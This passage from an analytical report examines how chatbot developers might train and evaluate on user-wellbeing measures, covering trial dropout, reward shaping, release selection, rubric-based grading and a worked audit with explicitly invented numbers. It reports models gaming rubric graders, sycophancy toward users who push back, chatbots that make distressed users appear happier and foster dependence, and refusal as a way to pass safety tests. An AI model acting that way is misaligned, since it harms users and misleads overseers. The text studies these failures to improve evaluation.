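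A wellbeing classifier would have had no conversations to analyze during those two weeks and little relevant evidence before them, since only 3.2% of the participants' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The benefit was limited, though, as mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the people most attached to it.

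Following every participant is hard. In this trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71, which may explain part of the gap. If the people missing from the one-day group were mostly less lonely than average, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI.

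Zhao and colleagues dealt with dropout in two ways. Their main analysis used every completed survey, even those from people who later dropped out. It assumed that people who dropped out were similar to people who stayed, after accounting for what the researchers already knew about them. As a check, they also gave more weight to finishers who resembled those who had dropped out. If only half the people of a certain kind finish, for example, each one who does counts twice. The results were similar, but neither method can account for something the researchers never recorded, such as a breakup that made someone both lonelier and less inclined to fill in surveys.

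A more cautious approach is to estimate how much dropout could have changed the result. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback online, lost 32.8% of its control group and 28.5% of one treated group, mostly because people had deleted the questions the researchers were following. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear, so answered questions were overrepresented among those left in the control group. The researchers used Lee bounds, which trim the group that kept more people until both groups have the same retention rate, first by removing the highest results and then by removing the lowest instead. The effects persisted in both cases.

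In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the surplus is about 13.5% of the two-week group's finishers. If loneliness is normally distributed, removing that many from either end moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The published effect is a fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, so by this rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere between a fall of 0.35 and a rise of 0.15. It is probably much closer to the published figure, because the calculation ignores what people reported at the start and assumes the most lopsided drop-out possible. But in that extreme case, the gap of 12 percentage points in completion would shift the estimate by more than the size of the published effect.

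Some trials analyse only the people who finish. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) analysed 155 of its 183 participants this way, as planned in advance. Drop-out was low and fairly even between the chatbot and control groups, so the bias is probably small, although different kinds of people may have left each group. The risk is greater in the OpenAI–MIT trial, where only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. Recruiting more people wouldn't remove that uncertainty if the same kinds of people kept dropping out, so a company would learn more by tracking down some of those who left.

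## Ways to use wellbeing measures with less damage

A company that refuses to train on a wellbeing score still has to reward its chatbot for something, and its most plentiful signals are thumbs-up ratings, hearts and return visits. Such signals produced Meta's goodbyes and probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, with no wellbeing classifier involved. A chatbot trained on approval still affects users' wellbeing, but the company isn't measuring the effect.

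The best argument for using wellbeing measures is that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also change people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits this. Anderson and colleagues make this argument in reply to the objection that following users over time is too noisy and too intrusive. They agree that it is difficult and has to protect privacy, so they want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They also doubt that a company could solve the problem by redesigning the app without changing how it trains the model, because a model trained for approval would keep counteracting the redesign.

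### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode in which users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge (does what they ask), a collaborator (thinks with them) or a coach (challenges them). When the chatbot disagrees with a user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Ordinary training would continue for tasks like coding and summarising.

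They describe three kinds of training signal, using the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signs of romantic interest, much like the woman with the Sunday question. The easiest signal to collect comes from scoring single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Somebody would first have to show that this behaviour leads to better outcomes.

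The second signal comes from a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The developer rewards each reply by how much it changes the prediction, a method called potential-based shaping. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the first reply and 0.7 after the second, and a survey a month later puts the actual outcome at 0.6. The replies receive rewards of −0.1 and +0.3, and a correction of −0.1 after the survey brings the total to 0.1, which is the actual outcome minus the first prediction. The chatbot gains nothing by inflating the prediction partway through, because the correction subtracts the excess.

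That protection depends on users answering the survey, and most probably won't. If a user never answers and the developer keeps the 0.7, the value model's prediction becomes the reward, and the chatbot can over-optimise it like any other proxy.

The slowest signal to collect is a comparison of whole conversations by how they turned out, with those that led to less regret or more clarity rated higher. The developer doesn't have to guess which reply helped, but has to wait weeks or months for each label.

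Anderson and colleagues respond to concerns about paternalism by relying on choice, openness and the ability to switch back, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their response seems good enough for an adult who picks the coach knowing what it does. However, the same person can switch to the concierge at one in the morning, when a coach might be most useful.

The proposal deals best with relief that doesn't last, since it measures outcomes later, but it does less about the other failures. A chatbot can imitate "inviting another perspective" as easily as it can say "that sounds really hard". People who choose the coach mode, and people who answer surveys, probably differ from those who don't, so a company would have to randomise who is offered the coach mode to learn whether it works. A survey about regret scores the chatbot by the user's later standards, which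 the chatbot may have changed. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to explicitly limit unjustified agreement and manipulation, and the proposal depends heavily on how well those limits work.

### Monitoring and blocking releases

The simplest precaution is to run the classifier but keep its score out of training. Training then doesn't directly reward the chatbot for changing what users write, so the score is more likely to stay as accurate as it was when the developer tested it.

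Companies already use classifiers to help people during a conversation. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic describes one that scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. A false alarm in these systems leads to an unnecessary banner or a more cautious reply, but it isn't used to train the next model. Some people may still hide their distress to avoid the banner.

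A monitor that tracks only the average score will miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If their wellbeing scores all fell by half the scale, the average over all users would fall by less than 0.1% of the scale.

A company could also use the score to decide which versions to release. This would again optimise for the score, even though no model trains on it. For example, a team might build ten candidates every month and launch the one with the highest score. If the candidates' real effects on users have a spread of 0.02 standard deviations, and the classifier's errors about them, such as scoring a breezy tone too highly, have a spread of 0.04, the winner will score about 0.07 above the average candidate, but only a fifth of that lead will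 come from better effects on users. This assumes that the effects and errors are independent and normally distributed. If each winner is the starting point for the next ten candidates, after a year the score will have risen by 0.83 standard deviations and users' wellbeing by 0.17.

Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They studied the choice between replies, but a choice between releases has the same problem. The problem is worse when the errors are not independent. If the versions that are best at closing painful topics are also the least helpful, the selected version can be worse than the average candidate.

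A pass mark creates less pressure than a contest, because a version far above the mark gets no advantage over one that barely passes. But teams tend to adjust a failed version and try again. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the team submits ten variants with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The company should limit the number of attempts. It should also let a low score block a release without letting a high score justify one. Zuckerberg also set a launch rule, that a change must not lower Facebook's metric by much, and it kept a harmful part of the formula in place.

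### An outcome kept out of training

The company also needs a measure that it never uses in training. A private questionnaire some weeks later would work, as long as it also goes to users who have left. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the decision a user was facing.

A large company can do this. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 6,300 answers per version. If 30% of people reply, the company must ask 21,000 people per version. The main drawback is delay, since a team that releases a model every month would have to wait two months for results on each one.

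Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. It proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance.

Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first and, once they are validated, for training as well. Training on them undermines their use for evaluation, because a chatbot trained to improve users' answers to certain questions may learn to do so without improving anything else. Surveying a fresh group of users wouldn't reveal this, because the chatbot would have the same effect on them. A developer could train on one outcome, such as regret about a decision, and reserve others for evaluation, such as loneliness and time spent with friends.

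Questionnaires reduce the problems of brief relief and missing users. They don't solve the problems of changed standards or concealment, since some people hide distress on forms too.

### Scoring the assistant's conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published work on judging what the chatbot does instead of how the user seems to feel. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. In one example, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes the conversations feel easier.

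OpenAI reports three results for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

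The automated result's rise from 50% to 97% means 94% fewer failures, more than twice the reduction that clinicians found. The comparison is loose because the two results use different older models as baselines. But OpenAI uses the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so the automated result partly measures how well the model learned the guides. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

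OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes it among the tests for users under 18, and Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor. The card also reports how often the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model could pass many safety tests by refusing to discuss anything sad.

Anthropic used conduct scores directly in training. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. People pushed back most often about relationships, so Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations with the same kinds of pushback. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. In a stress test built from real conversations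 that had gone badly, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

Anthropic says it can't tell how much this training contributed, because many things change between models. The grader is another reason for caution, since *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" as a common flaw in evaluations. Anthropic's staff did check a small sample of the grades by hand.

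Conduct scoring removes several of the incentives that a wellbeing score creates. Take the user with the cover letter who hasn't slept properly in weeks. If, under the criteria, a good reply asks about the sleep, the chatbot is rewarded for asking, even if the user's answer is miserable. It gets no extra reward when a user goes quiet, cheers up for ten minutes or leaves.

But a model can also learn to satisfy criteria without giving better replies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models, not used in training, checked its grading. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between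 15% and 21%. The most common grading mistake was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. If a criterion requires the chatbot to acknowledge the user's feelings and check that the user is safe, a weak grader might give credit for sympathy alone.

A better grader can't fix a bad list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a grader using the list preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the list preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The survey attributes this to the list putting 90% of its weight on things a reply should contain. The trained model's replies became longer, contained more claims and were less accurate. Clinicians' criteria should therefore also cover what to leave out, since someone lying awake after a breakup doesn't need a reply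 with nine recommended elements.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would raise the reward every time. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for their largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak when half of the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were used. This is a useful improvement for almost no extra work, but most of the decline remained.

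Conduct that nobody scores may also improve more slowly. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that their responses about suicide, where companies had concentrated their efforts, had improved significantly, but it judged the chatbots unsafe for teenagers with the full range of other mental health conditions.

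The more basic limitation is that good conduct doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Clinicians may approve of a reply that suggests a helpline, but nobody in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported calling one, so the developer still needs to find out what happens to users.

### Floors instead of weights

Developers who combine a wellbeing score with other goals usually add the scores together, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. Suppose the reward is the wellbeing score plus half of an honesty score. A comforting lie that raises the wellbeing score by 0.2 and lowers the honesty score by 0.3 increases the reward by 0.05.

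Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, show how a total can hide such trades. They compared OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, crisis detection improved from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, but the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The change in the weighted total, from 9.07 to 9.20, wasn't significant. The scores came from an automated rating product, so they are weak evidence about the models, but a total can hide opposing changes even when the ratings are accurate.

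With a floor, the developer raises the wellbeing score only as far as honesty and helpfulness stay above set levels. For example, training can automatically increase the weight on honesty whenever measured honesty drops below its floor, until honesty recovers. In Meta's experiment, a floor of 1.50 on the helpfulness score would have ruled out both versions trained on hearts, which scored 1.46 and 1.28. A floor of 1.45 would have allowed the moderate version, even though it produced extra goodbyes.

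If training only has to keep honesty above a floor, it will tend to lower honesty to that floor when doing so raises the wellbeing score. With a floor of 90%, a chatbot that is honest 95% of the time could become five points less honest, so the floor should be close to the current level.

An average honesty score can also hide a large drop in a small share of conversations. About 6% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled were requests for personal guidance. If honesty in those conversations fell from 90% to 60%, overall honesty would drop by only 1.8 points. The developer therefore needs separate honesty floors for personal conversations and for users who are upset. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were least accurate with upset users. These floors could still miss a group that the chatbot has learned to recognise but the developer hasn't, such as the gullible users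 who made up 2% of all users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Several scorers

Another standard remedy, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), is to train with several reward models instead of one. A cautious developer would use the lowest score, so that a reply has to score well on all of them.

Requiring several scorers to approve a reply helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three scorers each wrongly approve 10% of bad replies, independently of one another, only 0.1% of bad replies will get past all three. If every scorer shares a flaw that makes it approve the same 8% of bad replies, at least 8% will get through, however many such scorers the developer adds. Requiring agreement also rejects more good replies. If each scorer independently approves 90% of good replies, all three will approve only 73%.

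Different language models may well make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly identical. Three classifiers that all score "thanks, I feel better" as a real improvement therefore provide little more protection than one. It would be better to combine scorers that use different evidence, such as one for what the user writes, one for the assistant's conduct and one for factual accuracy. A reply that cheers someone up with a falsehood should then fail at least one of them. However, a conversation in which the user politely hides their distress from a well-behaved, accurate assistant would still pass all three.

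### Stopping early and reading transcripts

Training on a proxy often helps before it does harm, so a developer can try to stop at the right time. In a medical test by Yang and colleagues, the score from the judge used in training did not show when to stop. It kept climbing to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to tell when to stop training than using a panel of strong judges. They show the model the list of criteria, have it write replies, and then measure how likely the same model would be to write those replies without the list. The model's behavior with and without the list becomes more similar as it absorbs the criteria. In all four of their main training runs, the two were most similar within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This method could help with conduct scoring, but it doesn't work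 with a classifier that only outputs a wellbeing score, because there are no criteria to show the model. Stopping early also can't help if the chatbot learns to close painful topics in the first few steps.

People should also read some conversations. Anthropic recommends checking graders against experts' labels and inspecting a sample of transcripts by hand. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare problems. If something harmful happens in one conversation in a thousand, 300 random transcripts have a 74% chance of including no example, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Reviewers will find more by reading conversations where the score would miss harm: those with the biggest gains, those that ended just after someone mentioned a problem, and those of the heaviest users. Reviewers shouldn't know which version they are reading.

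Privacy limits this kind of audit. Anthropic's staff checked grades on conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, and people who press a feedback button may not be typical users. A company could instead ask a random sample of users for permission, though some of the people whose conversations it most needs to check will refuse.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company has trained a new version of its chatbot partly on a wellbeing score. It randomly assigns 20,000 people to the old version and 20,000 to the new one. After eight weeks, it sends everyone a questionnaire, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and 35% of each group reply. The results here are invented.

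| Result after eight weeks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing score of active users | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| The same conversations, scored without the chatbot's messages | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Score that these active users had before the test | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Distressed users who say so in the chat | 50% | 35% |
| Wellbeing on the questionnaire, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.01 |
| People who say they would find it hard to stop using the chatbot | 9% | 13% |
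| Replies that clinicians accept | 82% | 82% |
| False beliefs corrected when the user is upset | 88% | 80% |

The score rose by 0.06. Leaving out the chatbot's messages reduces the gap to 0.04, so about 0.02 came from the chatbot's wording. The two groups started out alike, but the people still using the new version had scored 0.01 higher before the test than those still using the old one, which means the new version lost more of its unhappy users. Subtracting that 0.01 leaves a gap of 0.03.

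To explain the rest, the team compares people who gave similar answers on the questionnaire. At the same level of reported wellbeing, users of the new version score 0.03 higher in the chat, after the same corrections. They are writing more cheerfully without feeling better, which fits the fall in the share of distressed users who say they are distressed. The three parts could overlap, so the team should treat the breakdown as approximate.

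The questionnaire results support the same conclusion. With 7,000 answers from each group, the margin of error is about 0.03 standard deviations, so an improvement of more than 0.04 is unlikely. This assumes that similar kinds of people replied in both groups. If the response rates had been 36% and 34%, the most uneven pattern of missing answers could have shifted the result by about 0.12 in either direction, and the team would have had to collect more replies before concluding anything.

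The company shouldn't launch this version, although it would have passed if clinicians' ratings were the only test. Users are no better off, more of them depend on the chatbot, and it corrects upset people less often.

Suppose the team had also tested a third version. Its wellbeing score is 0.59, slightly below the old version's, but 60% of distressed users tell it how they feel, and wellbeing on the questionnaire is 0.06 standard deviations higher. If honesty and dependence are no worse, the team should launch this version, though a team that looked only at the score would have discarded it first. If the team chose this version from ten candidates because of its questionnaire result, the team should repeat the questionnaire with new users before launch, because the best of ten results is usually partly luck.
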